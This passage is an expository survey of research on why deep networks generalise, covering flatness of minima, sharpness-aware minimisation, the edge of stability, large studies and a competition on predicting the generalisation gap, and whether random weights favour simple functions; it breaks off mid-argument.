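*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed that flatness, as usually defined, can change when the network's function does not. Multiplying the input of a ReLU by 10 multiplies its output by 10, so a ReLU network computes the same function if all the weights in one layer are multiplied by 10 and those in the next layer are divided by 10. Its training loss, test loss and generalisation gap stay the same, but the second derivatives of the training loss are 100 times smaller for the enlarged layer and 100 times larger for the shrunken layer.

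The smallest example has two weights, $u$ and $v$, and predicts $v\max(ux,0)$. Suppose the only training example is $x=1$ with $y=1$ and the loss is half the squared error, $\frac12(uv-1)^2$. Every pair of positive weights with $uv=1$ fits exactly and makes the same prediction for every input. At such a pair,

$$H=\begin{pmatrix} v^2 & 1\\ 1& u^2\end{pmatrix},\qquad \lambda_{\max}=u^2+v^2$$

| Weights $(u,v)$ | Prediction for $x=1$ | $\lambda_{\max}$ | Worst rise within radius 0.1 | Worst rise for relative changes of total size 0.1 |
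|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,1)$ | 1 | 2 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| $(10,0.1)$ | 1 | 100.01 | 0.50 | 0.011 |

By either standard definition, the second pair is about 50 times as sharp as the first, and larger scaling factors make it arbitrarily sharp. Dinh and colleagues prove that any minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer has an equivalent copy with arbitrarily large $\lambda_{\max}$, provided $H$ is not zero. In deeper networks, a similar rescaling can make many eigenvalues large at once.

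Defining flatness as the size of the connected low-loss region around a minimum also fails, because that region can be infinite for every minimum. In the example, the strip between the curves $uv=0.9$ and $uv=1.1$ has width $0.2/u$ at $u$. Its area up to $u=U$ grows without limit, like $0.2\ln U$, so every exact fit lies in a region of infinite area. Dinh and colleagues prove the same for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, so all minima of these networks are equally flat by this definition.

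The bit count $B$ is less sensitive to rescaling than the curvature is. Rescaling makes the tolerances in one layer ten times wider and those in the next ten times narrower, so $B$ stays the same if the two layers have equal numbers of weights. Otherwise, $B$ changes by about 3.3 bits for each extra weight in the larger layer.

The objection shows that the sharpness of a weight setting alone cannot determine how well the network generalises, but not that training ever arrives at lopsided settings like $(10,0.1)$. Dinh and colleagues accept that, among minima found by standard algorithms, those that generalise well have tended to be flatter.

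### Measures that ignore rescaling

One repair is to measure each weight's change relative to its size. Matveev and colleagues trace this measure, called adaptive sharpness, to a 2021 paper by Kwon and colleagues. In its simplest form it is

$$\max_{\sum_i(\delta_i/\theta_i)^2\le\rho^2} L(\theta+\delta)-L(\theta)$$

When a weight grows tenfold, the changes allowed to it also grow tenfold, so the result stays the same. The last column of the table, which uses $\rho=0.1$, gives 0.011 for both pairs.

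Another method draws random directions in weight space and scales them to the size of the weights in each filter or unit. Neither method corrects for every way of reparameterising a network. Dinh and colleagues point out that an invertible change of parameters can turn a sharp minimum into a flat one without changing the network's predictions. A flatness measure is therefore meaningful only for a stated parameterisation.

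### Training for flatness

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, made the worst nearby loss the quantity to minimise:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho}\ L(\theta+\delta)$$

Finding the exact worst point would be too slow, so sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) approximates it. Each training step has four parts:

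1. Compute the gradient $g$ of the loss on a batch.
2. Move uphill by a distance $\rho$, to $\theta+\rho\,g/\lVert g\rVert$. If the loss were linear near $\theta$, this would be the worst point within the radius.
3. Compute the gradient at that point.
4. Go back to $\theta$ and take an ordinary descent step with the gradient from the uphill point.

Each step needs two gradient computations, so it costs roughly twice as much as a step of SGD.

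The one-dimensional loss $\frac12\lambda\theta^2$ shows why sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) discourages sharp minima. Suppose the learning rate is 0.01, $\rho=0.05$ and training starts at $\theta=0.01$. With $\lambda=100$, ordinary gradient descent reaches the minimum in one step. SAM instead uses the gradient a distance $\rho$ uphill, at 0.06, where it is 6. This step takes it to $-0.05$, and it then bounces between $-0.05$ and $0.05$ for ever. With $\lambda=1$, it ends up bouncing between about $-0.00025$ and $0.00025$. In a network with many exact fits, the bouncing in steep directions can push the weights towards flatter ones.

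Foret and colleagues report that SAM improved test performance on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and fine-tuning tasks, and set new best results on several of them. SAM also resisted wrong labels about as well as the best methods designed for that purpose. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) found only slight gains when they trained a small fully connected network on MNIST. SAM raised test accuracy from 97.7% to 97.8% with all the training data, and from 67.5% to 67.8% with 0.1% of it.

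The success of SAM would be good evidence for flatness if SAM changed nothing else. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, examined two-layer ReLU networks and found three situations, depending on the data and the architecture:

- Flatness provably implies good generalisation.
- Some of the flattest networks generalise badly, and algorithms that minimise sharpness fail too.
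- Some of the flattest networks generalise badly, but algorithms that minimise sharpness still find networks that generalise well.

In the last case, low sharpness cannot explain the good result, because other equally flat networks generalise badly. Something else about the algorithm must keep it from reaching them.

Larger experiments have also weakened the link between sharpness and generalisation. According to Matveev and colleagues, several studies found little correlation between the two, even with adaptive sharpness, and sharper minima sometimes generalised better. They single out *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023), in which Andriushchenko and colleagues found that generalisation correlated with training settings such as the learning rate. A setting that affects both sharpness and test error can make them correlate without either causing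 the other.

### The edge of stability

The learning rate limits how sharp a minimum gradient descent can converge to. In a valley with curvature $\lambda$, each step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the bottom by $|1-\eta\lambda|$, so the distance shrinks only if $\lambda<2/\eta$. With a learning rate of 0.01, the limit is 200. At a curvature of 150 the distance halves at each step, while at 250 it grows by half.

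Textbook advice was therefore to keep the learning rate small enough for the curvature. In 2021, Cohen and colleagues found that networks trained with the whole training set at each step do not stay within this limit. According to Matveev and colleagues' summary, the sharpness rises during training until it reaches $2/\eta$ and then hovers at or slightly above that value, a regime called the edge of stability. The loss stops falling smoothly but keeps falling on average, and faster than it would with a learning rate reduced to stay below the limit. The weights oscillate across the steep direction and drift towards flatter regions.

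Gradient descent with a fixed learning rate $\eta$ can settle only at a minimum whose sharpness is below $2/\eta$. With SGD, this limit also depends on the batch size. In the two-weight example, a learning rate of 0.1 gives a limit of 20, so training could settle at $(1,1)$ but not at $(10,0.1)$, although the two make identical predictions. The limit improves generalisation only if it also excludes functions that predict badly.

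### Norm against sharpness

The runs by Matveev and colleagues at different learning rates test this because they all started from the same weights and ended at the same training loss. Most of the networks were small and trained on 5,000 images from MNIST or CIFAR-10, because measuring sharpness takes a lot of computation. Each training step used the whole training set to keep batch noise out of the comparison.

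The final sharpness and weight norm hardly depended on the learning rate $\eta$ below a critical value of about $2/s$, where $s$ is the greatest sharpness along the gradient flow path to the same loss. Above this value, the behaviour changed abruptly, with sharpness falling in proportion to $1/\eta$ and the norm growing. The same trade-off between sharpness and norm appeared with rescaling-invariant measures of sharpness.

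In some settings, test loss was U-shaped in the learning rate, with its lowest point at an intermediate value. The U-shape was clear on MNIST with squared loss, weaker on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy, and absent on CIFAR-10 with squared loss. Where there was no U-shape, test loss either improved with larger learning rates or showed no trend. Low sharpness therefore coincided with good generalisation only in some settings.

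They explain the U-shape with a model whose coefficients are squares, $w_1^2x_1+w_2^2x_2$. For the earlier single example, $x=(1,2)$ with $y=5$, the exact fits have coefficients $c_1$ and $c_2$ with $c_1+2c_2=5$, and their sharpness is $4(c_1+4c_2)$. Suppose the true rule is $y=x_1+2x_2$ and new inputs have independent features with mean 0 and variance 1.

| Exact fit $(c_1,c_2)$ | Sum of coefficients | Sharpness | Squared error on new data |
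|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,2.5)$ | 2.5 | 40 | 1.25 |
| $(1,2)$ | 3 | 36 | 0 |
| $(5,0)$ | 5 | 20 | 20 |

As before, a tiny learning rate and a start near zero lead to $(0,2.5)$. A learning rate of about 0.056 limits sharpness to 36, which excludes that fit but allows the true rule. Larger rates would force training towards the flattest fit, which is by far the worst of the three, though in practice gradient descent often diverges before reaching it. With a different true rule, a different fit would be best. Matveev and colleagues show in a similar setting, with random data, that neither the smallest norm nor the lowest sharpness gives the lowest expected error. But in a simple classification problem, they found that the flattest solution does better than the smallest-norm solution.

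### The shape of the data

Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, showed when the ceiling on sharpness excludes bad solutions for two-layer ReLU networks. They studied every network with $\lambda_{\max}\le 2/\eta$, whether or not training has converged.

This condition limits a sum over the hidden units, in which each unit contributes the size of its weights times a factor that grows with the square of the share of training examples that activate it. All else being equal, a unit that is active on 1% of the examples counts 1/2,500 as much as one that is active on half of them. Low sharpness therefore restrains units that respond to many examples but barely restrains those that respond to one or two, which are the units a network needs for memorising.

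How much memorising is possible depends on whether a single unit can isolate a single training example. When the inputs lie on the surface of a sphere, it always can, because a flat cut can slice off a small cap around any point. Liang and colleagues prove that a network with at most $n$ hidden units can then fit any labels of size up to $D$ on $n$ distinct inputs, with

$$\lambda_{\max}\le 1+\frac{D^2+2}{n}$$

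The sharpness is low because the loss is an average over $n$ examples, so a unit that responds to one of them adds only about $1/n$ to the curvature. With 50,000 examples and labels between −1 and 1, the bound on the sharpness is 1.00006. Gradient descent could stay at such a network with any learning rate up to nearly 2, even if all the labels are random. So no guarantee based on this kind of flatness alone can hold for every distribution of inputs.

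The result is different when the inputs lie on a few low-dimensional pieces. On a line, a unit switches on at one point and stays on beyond it, so isolating examples in the middle is harder. For inputs spread over several $m$-dimensional balls, Liang and colleagues prove that the gap shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/(2m+4)}$, up to logarithms and constants, however many dimensions the surrounding space has. This rate is slow. For lines it is $n^{-1/6}$, so halving the bound takes 64 times as many examples.

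They checked this by training networks of the same kind on 50-dimensional inputs with noisy labels, where the noise had variance 1, and comparing the predictions on the training inputs with the noise-free values. When the inputs lay on a sphere, the mean squared error was 1.0249, so the network had memorised the noise. When they lay on a union of 20 lines, it was 0.07. Most units in the sphere network were active on fewer than 10% of the examples, while many units in the network trained on the lines were active on 10% to 40%.

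Real images are only roughly low-dimensional, but the effect is still visible. With 30,000 inputs and labels from the same rule, a network fitted the noise quickly on Gaussian inputs but resisted it for tens of thousands of steps on MNIST digits. Zhang and colleagues similarly found in 2016 that Inception began to fit random labels sooner on noise images than on photographs. The theorems cover only two-layer networks, and Liang and colleagues regard extending them to deep networks as a substantial problem.

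### Sharp minima from more data

Fan and colleagues tested flatness by varying the amount of training data rather than the optimiser, a comparison that earlier studies had mostly left out. They trained networks on sets of different sizes, then measured how flat the smallest set's loss was around each network. For example, a network trained on 60,000 MNIST digits also fits any 60 of those digits, so it is a valid solution to the 60-digit problem.

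To measure flatness, they moved the weights in 500 random directions, scaled to the size of each filter, and recorded how far the weights could move before the training loss reached 0.1. From these distances they estimated the volume of the low-loss region around each network. When the loss was computed on the 60 digits, the network trained on them sat in a much larger region than the one trained on 60,000, but its test accuracy was 67.5%, against 97.7% for the sharper network. On CIFAR-10, the flatter network also had the lower test accuracy.

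The estimate is imperfect because the largest distance found dominates it and because it counts only points that a straight line from the minimum can reach. But on MNIST and CIFAR-10 the differences were large, and the ordering did not depend on how the distances were summarised. On two smaller problems, arithmetic modulo 97 and classifying points on interleaved spirals, the differences were similar in size to those between random seeds, and the networks trained on more data sometimes had flatter minima.

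These results are consistent with the benefits of SAM. For a fixed training set, Fan and colleagues also found that SAM and smaller batches led to larger regions and better accuracy. Adding wrongly labelled examples, even only about 3% of the original number, usually produced smaller regions and worse networks. Most sharp minima therefore generalise poorly, but a few generalise very well. Fan and colleagues suggest that training misses those few because they occupy so little of the weight space. This explanation relies on volume and does not require flatness to cause good predictions.

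They also do not contradict the description-length argument, which implies that a network that needs few bits is unlikely to have a large gap, provided there are enough training examples relative to the number of bits. The argument does not imply that a network that needs many bits by this count will do badly. With 60 training examples, even a very flat network needs too many bits for the argument to guarantee anything.

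Flatness and accuracy also moved in opposite directions within a single training run on arithmetic modulo 97. Fan and colleagues trained on 2,822 examples, just under a third of all possible sums, and continued from 500 epochs to 5,000. The training loss barely changed. Test accuracy stayed level for a long time and then rose sharply (grokking), while the volume of the low-loss region shrank steadily. Earlier work on this task found that the final network uses the cyclic structure of the problem and compresses well. Because its weights follow a pattern, such a network can have a short description even though each weight needs high precision. A measure that counts the tolerance of each weight separately does not capture this pattern.

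## 2019 to 2023: testing many explanations on thousands of networks

Norms, margins and flatness each predicted generalisation in some experiments but not in others. Most of those experiments compared only a few networks and varied one or two training settings. In 2019 a team at Google tested many explanations side by side. Each explanation leads to a complexity measure, a number computed from a trained network and its training data without using test examples. For instance, if small weights explain small generalisation gaps, networks with smaller weights should have smaller gaps. To test a measure, researchers train many networks, compute the measure on each, and check whether it ranks them in the same order as their generalisation gaps. Because the test checks only the order, a measure can pass even if the guarantee behind it is vacuous.

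### Scoring a ranking

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, scored the agreement with Kendall's rank correlation. For each pair of networks, they checked whether the one with the larger measure also had the larger gap:

$$\tau=\frac{\text{agreeing pairs}-\text{disagreeing pairs}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The score is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one reverses the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Without ties, a score of 0.5 means that 75% of pairs agree.

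A high score can be misleading. Suppose someone trains four networks, one for each combination of two learning rates and two widths, using the whole training set at every step. At the edge of stability, the sharpness settles near 2 divided by the learning rate, whatever the width.

| Learning rate | Width | Sharpness | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Narrow | 200 | 15 |
| 0.01 | Wide | 200 | 12 |
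| 0.1 | Narrow | 20 | 9 |
| 0.1 | Wide | 20 | 6 |

Four of the six pairs differ in learning rate, and in all four the sharper network has the larger gap. The other two pairs are tied on sharpness and add nothing to the numerator, so $\tau=4/6\approx0.67$. This does not establish that flatness explains the smaller gaps, because sharpness here varies only with the learning rate, which may have changed the gap in some other way.

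Jiang and colleagues therefore also computed $\tau$ for one hyperparameter at a time, comparing only networks that were otherwise identical, and averaged the results into a score called $\Psi$. In the example, sharpness has a $\tau$ of 1 for learning rate and 0 for width, so $\Psi=0.5$. With seven hyperparameters, a measure that tracks only one has a $\Psi$ of at most 1/7. In their data, a measure that tracked only depth would have had a $\tau$ of 0.362 but a $\Psi$ of 0.11.

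This doesn't remove the confounding completely, since sharpness still scores 1 for learning rate in the example. For a stricter test, they fixed the values of up to two hyperparameters and calculated how much information the measure still gave about which of two networks had the larger gap. In the example, sharpness adds no information once the learning rates are known, so it scores 0.

### Forty measures

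Jiang and colleagues varied batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and the choice of optimiser. Three values of each gave $3^7=2{,}187$ convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. Five repetitions and a further run on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, brought the total to more than 10,000. They stopped training when the cross-entropy reached 0.01, because a fixed number of epochs would have left the networks with different training losses, and those differences could have predicted the gap. They also left out data augmentation, which prevented many networks from reaching that loss.

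The table shows some of the 40 measures on CIFAR-10. The last three columns give the scores for single hyperparameters.

| Measure | $\tau$ | $\Psi$ | Learning rate | Depth | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative sharpness | 0.484 | 0.516 | 0.762 | 0.824 | 0.148 |
| Sharpness bound | 0.400 | 0.398 | 0.716 | 0.816 | −0.359 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 | 0.049 | 0.934 | 0.270 |
| Variance of gradients at the end of training | 0.311 | 0.292 | 0.427 | 0.141 | 0.119 |
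| Inverse of the margin | 0.124 | 0.121 | 0.234 | 0.758 | −0.593 |
| Norm of the weights | 0.073 | 0.052 | 0.174 | 0.330 | −0.516 |
| Number of parameters | −0.175 | −0.154 | 0 | −0.909 | 0 |
| Distance from the starting weights | −0.263 | −0.341 | −0.718 | 0.526 | −0.833 |
| Spectral bound | −0.537 | −0.434 | −0.665 | −0.908 | −0.762 |
| True gap plus random noise of 2 points | 0.714 | 0.487 | 0.536 | 0.717 | 0.657 |

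Relative sharpness ranked the networks best. It is the inverse of the largest change to the weights, in proportion to their size, that keeps the training error within 10% in the worst direction. It ordered about 74% of pairs correctly and had a positive score for all seven hyperparameters. On the stricter test, which is scored from 0 to 1, it got 0.054, about the same as the true gap with 5 points of noise. Only a version of the spectral bound measured from the starting weights scored higher, at 0.056. The best measures therefore removed only about a twentieth of the uncertainty that remained once the least favourable two hyperparameters were known.

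The spectral bound ranked networks the wrong way round for every hyperparameter. Deeper networks had smaller gaps, but each extra layer adds a factor to the product of spectral norms. More dropout also reduced the gap while the norms grew. Because the ranking was consistently reversed, it still carried information about the gap, and the spectral bound scored higher on the stricter test than the path norm, which adds up products of squared weights along every path through the network. The reversed ranking contradicts the theory behind the spectral bound, in which a smaller product should mean a smaller gap.

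Margins helped only a little. An appendix table lists the inverse-margin scores with every sign reversed, but the SVHN results support the signs given here, because larger median margins went with smaller gaps.

### The worst case instead of the average

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) objected that averages hide failures. It argued that a satisfying theory should predict reasonably well throughout the range of settings it is meant to cover. The paper defined an environment as two hyperparameter settings that differ in one respect, such as a depth of 2 or 3. With ten random seeds for each setting, an environment contains 100 pairs of networks, one from each setting. The sign error of a measure is the share of pairs that it orders wrongly, so random guessing scores 0.5 on average. The paper judged each measure by its highest sign error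 in any environment.

"In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization" (2020) tested 24 measures with about 1.6 million rankings, varying the learning rate, depth, width, training set size and dataset (CIFAR-10 or SVHN). Every measure ordered all the pairs of networks wrongly in at least one environment.

This standard is harsh, because a measure that works in 999 environments out of 1,000 still fails. The results for each hyperparameter are more informative:

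- **Training set size:** most measures correctly predicted that more data shrinks the gap. Some based on products of layer norms grew with more data instead, mainly in shallow, narrow networks.
- **Depth:** many measures failed in most environments. One PAC-Bayes measure, which uses random weight changes scaled to each weight, did well for the change from 3 to 4 layers and failed completely from 4 to 5. Almost all of its failures were on CIFAR-10.
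- **Width:** only 328 of 4,000 environments had differences in the gap larger than the noise, and every measure had a worst-case error close to 1 among them.
- **Learning rate:** norm-based measures did better than the others.

The poor results for depth conflict with those of Jiang and colleagues. When Dziugaite and colleagues changed the depth on CIFAR-10, no measure did much better on average than a coin flip, whereas relative sharpness had scored 0.824 in the earlier study. Most of the networks in the earlier study used dropout, and none in the later one did. The earlier study also did not filter out differences smaller than the noise. Both studies found that path norms and PAC-Bayes measures of flatness did fairly well on average and that spectral measures did badly.

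### A competition to predict the gap

Several of the same researchers then ran a contest open to outsiders, described in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (Jiang, Foret and colleagues, 2020). Entrants submitted code that took a trained network and its training images and returned one number. The contest used eight groups of networks, four of them hidden until the final phase, and nearly all the networks fitted their training sets almost perfectly. The organisers scored entries with the stricter test from 2019, which holds some hyperparameters fixed.

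Natekar and Sharma (2020), in *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning*, won the competition by multiplying two quantities, neither of which came from a generalisation bound. The first, the Davies–Bouldin index, compares the spread of each class in a layer's outputs with the distance between classes, so it is small when the classes form tight, well-separated clusters. The second is how often the network misclassifies blends made by averaging two training images with the same label. A network that has memorised a wrongly labelled image is likely to misclassify blends that include it.

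The winning entry scored 44.0, 12.6, 9.2 and 25.9 on the four hidden groups, on a scale where 0 means no information. It had scored 0.00 on one practice group of CIFAR-10 networks. Two other measures from the same team, based on margins around altered training images, averaged 35.0 and 38.9 on the two groups used for the public leaderboard, where the winning entry averaged 23.9. On the hidden groups they averaged 9.3 and 13.9, against 22.9 for the winning entry. A measure's score on one collection of networks was therefore a poor predictor of its score on another.

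According to *Input margins can predict generalization too* (2023), the runners-up also measured how well networks performed on altered training images. *On Predicting Generalization using GANs* (2021) describes a simpler method that beat all of the top three teams on the groups that used CIFAR-10 or networks resembling VGG. It trains an image generator on the training set and uses the generator's labelled images as a substitute test set. The method is useful when test data are scarce, but it doesn't explain the generalisation gap because it doesn't connect the gap to any property of the network.

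### A limit on any such measure

All these tests check only whether a measure ranks networks in the right order of generalisation gap. Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) studied the size of the gap in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*. They proved that, in the overparameterised setting, no measure that depends only on the trained function, the training set and the class of functions can give the right size for every training algorithm and every data distribution.

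Suppose that there are 1,000 possible images, that the class contains every labelling of them, and that a fair coin decided each true label. Training uses 500 examples. Compare two algorithms that both fit the training set exactly:

- One has the true labelling built in by luck and always returns it, so its error is 0.
- The other picks a random labelling that fits the training examples. It has to guess on at least 500 images, so its expected error is at least 25%.

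Before anyone knows the true labels, both algorithms are equally likely to return any labelling that fits the training set. The measure therefore has the same inputs in both cases, and any prediction it gives is wrong by at least 12.5 percentage points in one of them. In general, for a class of VC dimension $d$ and $n$ training examples, the unavoidable error is about $(d-n)/4d$, which is at least 1/8 when $n\le d/2$.

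The theorem assumes that some function in the class labels everything correctly. It also defines "overparameterised" to mean that no algorithm can learn all the distributions under consideration from $n$ examples, regardless of the number of parameters. The collection in the example includes every possible labelling, and most of these are as arbitrary as the random labels of Zhang and colleagues. Real photographs are very different, and real networks are not trained with an algorithm that already contains the answer.

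A second theorem addresses part of this objection by letting the measure use a full description of the algorithm. If an algorithm learns some tasks well, its error cannot be predictable on all tasks. In one example, there are 11 classes and the labels are linear functions in arithmetic modulo 11. Any two of these functions disagree on 10/11 of inputs, so a learned function has an error of either 0 or 91%. When a small training set fits both a function that the algorithm favours and one that it does not, the algorithm returns the favoured one, and it is impossible to tell from the training set whether that function is correct. No estimate comes within about 45 percentage points of the true error more than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a random choice between 0 and 91%.

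Gastpar and colleagues conclude that anyone proposing a bound should state the distributions or algorithms for which it is tight, though they accept that others may interpret the theorems differently. The theorems don't rule out a tight bound for SGD on photographs, or a measure that orders networks correctly within a limited family. The large experiments test only this kind of ordering.

### Comparisons since 2024

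More recent comparisons have found similar instability. *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization* (2024) reports that the norm of the weights correlated more strongly with the gap than the fractal measures did. The norm's correlation was positive for regression tasks and negative for classification.

In *Position*, Zhang and Louis (2025) trained a ResNet-50 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, and changed one training setting at a time. With the smallest training sets, the path norm was about 100,000 under SGD with momentum and about 0.1 under Adam with the same learning rate. Cutting Adam's learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 raised the path norm to between 100,000 and a million, and it then fell by a factor of 10,000 as the training set grew. The test error barely changed between these settings.

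A PAC-Bayes measure was more stable, but it had almost the same value on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, where test errors differed greatly. A measure can therefore be stable without predicting test error well. The number of parameters was also among the most stable measures in these tests, even though it had ranked networks backwards in 2019.

Defenders of these measures reply that the optimiser affects generalisation, so a measure should respond to it. Zhang and Louis accept this when the predictions change, but they object to measures that change by orders of magnitude while the test error stays the same.

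Two studies from 2026 suggest that results depend on the range of networks tested. *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as Generalization Measures for DNNs Close to NTK Regime* (2026) evaluates a classical estimate of the gap, based on the variation between examples' gradients and the curvature of the loss. The estimate correlated strongly with the gap in networks with many parameters per training example, where training is close to that of a linear model. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) extends the ranking test to corrupted images. It avoids using a single correlation over all networks, because large changes in architecture or hyperparameters can dominate such a correlation.

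### Correlation and cause

A ranking experiment can provide strong evidence against an explanation. If smaller spectral norms were the main reason for small gaps, the spectral bound would not rank networks in the wrong order whenever the depth or the learning rate changes. A good ranking is weaker evidence in favour, because a training setting may affect both the measure and the gap. The stricter test of Jiang and colleagues reduces this problem, but it holds at most two of the seven hyperparameters fixed, since fixing all of them would leave nothing to compare. It also covers only the settings they varied, in fairly small convolutional image classifiers.

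The direct way to test whether a measure causes low error is to change the measure and leave everything else alone. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a support vector machine, where a valid bound on the error grows with the norm of the learned weights. Doubling the weights after training doubles the norm but changes no prediction, so the norm cannot cause the low error. The norm is small because the data allow a large margin and the algorithm searches for one. The bound is still useful for the weights that the algorithm normally produces.

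Zhang and Louis prove a similar result for networks whose normalisation layers make the output independent of the scale of the weights. Training these networks with an exponentially increasing learning rate and a matching weight decay schedule gives exactly the same predictions at every step as ordinary training, but the weights become much larger, and so do measures that depend on their raw size.

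Sharpness is harder to change in isolation. Sharpness-aware minimisation lowers it, but Wen and colleagues showed that this method can favour networks that generalise well for reasons other than flatness. Jiang and colleagues point out a similar weakness in adding a measure to the loss as a penalty. The penalty may make training harder, and it may have no effect if SGD already keeps the measure low, even though the measure matters.

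## 2021 to 2026: whether gradient descent is needed

Researchers can rarely change a network's sharpness or margin without changing something else. Replacing the training method is easier, because the network and the data can stay the same. Such experiments help to separate three possible causes of a small generalisation gap:

- the noise in SGD, which comes from estimating the gradient on a random batch at each step;
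- gradient descent itself, which moves the weights downhill from a particular start even when there is no noise;
- the architecture, which determines how much of the weight space produces each function.

Using the whole training set at every step removes the noise from sampling minibatches. Drawing weights at random until a network fits the training set removes gradient descent as well, so any generalisation that remains comes from the architecture and the distribution of the random weights.

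### Training without noise

In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with random crops and flips. SGD with batches of 128 took 117,000 steps in 300 epochs and reached 95.70% accuracy on held-out images. Full-batch gradient descent, which takes one step per epoch, reached 75.42% with the same settings. Adding simple random noise to the full gradient did not close the gap. The team then changed the full-batch training in stages.

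| Training | Steps | Held-out accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 117,000 | 95.70 |
| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 75.42 |
| Full batch, longer training | 3,000 | 87.36 |
| The same, with gradient clipping | 3,000 | 93.85 |
| The same, with a gradient penalty and twice the learning rate | 3,000 | 95.54 |
| The same, with the penalty computed on smaller batches | 3,000 | 95.68 |

Gradient clipping shortens the gradient whenever its length exceeds a limit, here 0.25. This reduces the harm from the sudden jumps in loss that occur at the edge of stability. Longer training and clipping closed 18.4 points of the 20.3-point gap and brought the training loss to a level similar to SGD's. Most of the gap therefore came from poor optimisation.

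The gradient penalty copies a preference that theory attributes to SGD, an extension of the implicit penalty that Barrett and Dherin derived for gradient descent. With learning rate $\eta$ and $m$ batches, the penalty is approximately

$$\frac{\eta}{4m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\lVert g_j\rVert^2=\frac{\eta}{4}\left(\lVert g\rVert^2+\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\lVert g_j-g\rVert^2\right)$$

where $g_j$ is the gradient on batch $j$ and $g$ is the full gradient. SGD therefore also penalises disagreement between batches. If two batches have gradients of 3 and −3, the full gradient is zero and full-batch training has no penalty, but the average squared batch gradient is 9.

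Geiping and colleagues added this penalty to the loss, using batches that they never reshuffled. Adding it to SGD as well barely changed SGD's accuracy (95.81%), as expected if SGD already has this preference.

The random crops and flips still added noise. To remove it, the team drew ten altered versions of every image in advance and trained on that fixed set. Full-batch training reached 95.11%, compared with 95.20% for SGD on the same images. Without altered images, full-batch training reached 89.17% and SGD reached 90.07% after retuning.

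Noise is therefore not necessary for good generalisation in these networks. But the penalty deliberately reproduces part of SGD's behaviour, so the experiment does not show that every method of lowering the loss would generalise equally well. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2020) give some evidence on that question in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*. They trained a VGG13 network with 13 optimisers, two of which did not follow the gradient. The results differed, but all 13 networks generalised far better than a linear model. They concluded that the shape of the loss matters more than the choice of optimiser.

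### Why random weights favour simple functions

The shape of the loss depends on the architecture, which determines which function each weight setting produces. Many settings produce the same function, and some functions are produced by far more settings than others.

A small example shows how this favours simple functions. Suppose a network has two hidden units, each with ten input weights and one output weight, and every weight is −1, 0 or 1. If a function needs only one of the units, the other unit's output weight can be zero, and its ten input weights can then take any values. This gives at least $3^{10}=59{,}049$ settings for each choice of the unit in use. A function that needs exact values for all 22 weights has one setting for each ordering of the two units. A random draw of the weights is therefore at least 59,000 times as likely to produce the simpler function.

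*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) summarises the evidence that larger networks behave similarly. In 2019, Valle-Pérez and colleagues found that the probability of random weights producing a given function varies by orders of magnitude and falls roughly exponentially with the length of the function's shortest description. If the probability halved with each extra bit, a function that takes ten more bits to describe would be about 1,000 times less likely. In 2025, Mingard and colleagues found a similar exponential relation, and when they weakened it by moving the networks into a "chaotic" regime, generalisation got worse.

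In 2021, Mingard and colleagues argued that SGD behaves much like a Bayesian sampler, meaning that the chance of training finding a given function is close to that function's share of the random networks that fit the training data. If so, the architecture would explain most of the preference for simple functions. However, Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, point out that the argument relies on an approximation that requires infinite width, so it does not apply to practical networks.

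A preference for simple functions helps only when the true rule is simple in the same sense. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, tested this by changing the activation function, the nonlinear step that each unit applies to its input. They built on evidence that ReLU activations are largely responsible for the preference. They repeatedly trained networks from new random weights and adjusted the activation function to lower validation loss.

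On image classification, the learned activation functions did little better than ReLUs, and those that started as ReLUs ended close to a smooth variant already in common use. When networks were trained on the same images to output the digit as a number (regression), the learned functions gave clear improvements. They also closed the gap between ordinary networks and decision trees across 16 tabular datasets. In both cases, the better networks computed more complex functions. Standard architectures therefore suit classifying photographs and digits particularly well. However, all these networks learned by gradient descent, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the architecture from that of the optimiser.

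### How guessing limits the effective number of functions

One way to test whether generalisation needs gradient descent is to replace it with guess and check, which draws random weights repeatedly until the network classifies every training example correctly. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) proved that this procedure generalises well if a random draw has a reasonable chance of giving the right function.

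Suppose that a "teacher" network labels every example correctly, and let $p$ be the probability that random weights produce exactly the teacher's function. The argument has four steps:

1. The random draws do not depend on the training data, so one can imagine writing down the whole sequence of networks before seeing any examples.
2. On average, the teacher's function appears after $1/p$ draws. Guess and check stops there at the latest, because that function fits every training set. It therefore effectively chooses from a list of about $M=1/p$ functions.
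3. A function with a population error of at least $\varepsilon$ fits $n$ independent examples with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n\le e^{-\varepsilon n}$.
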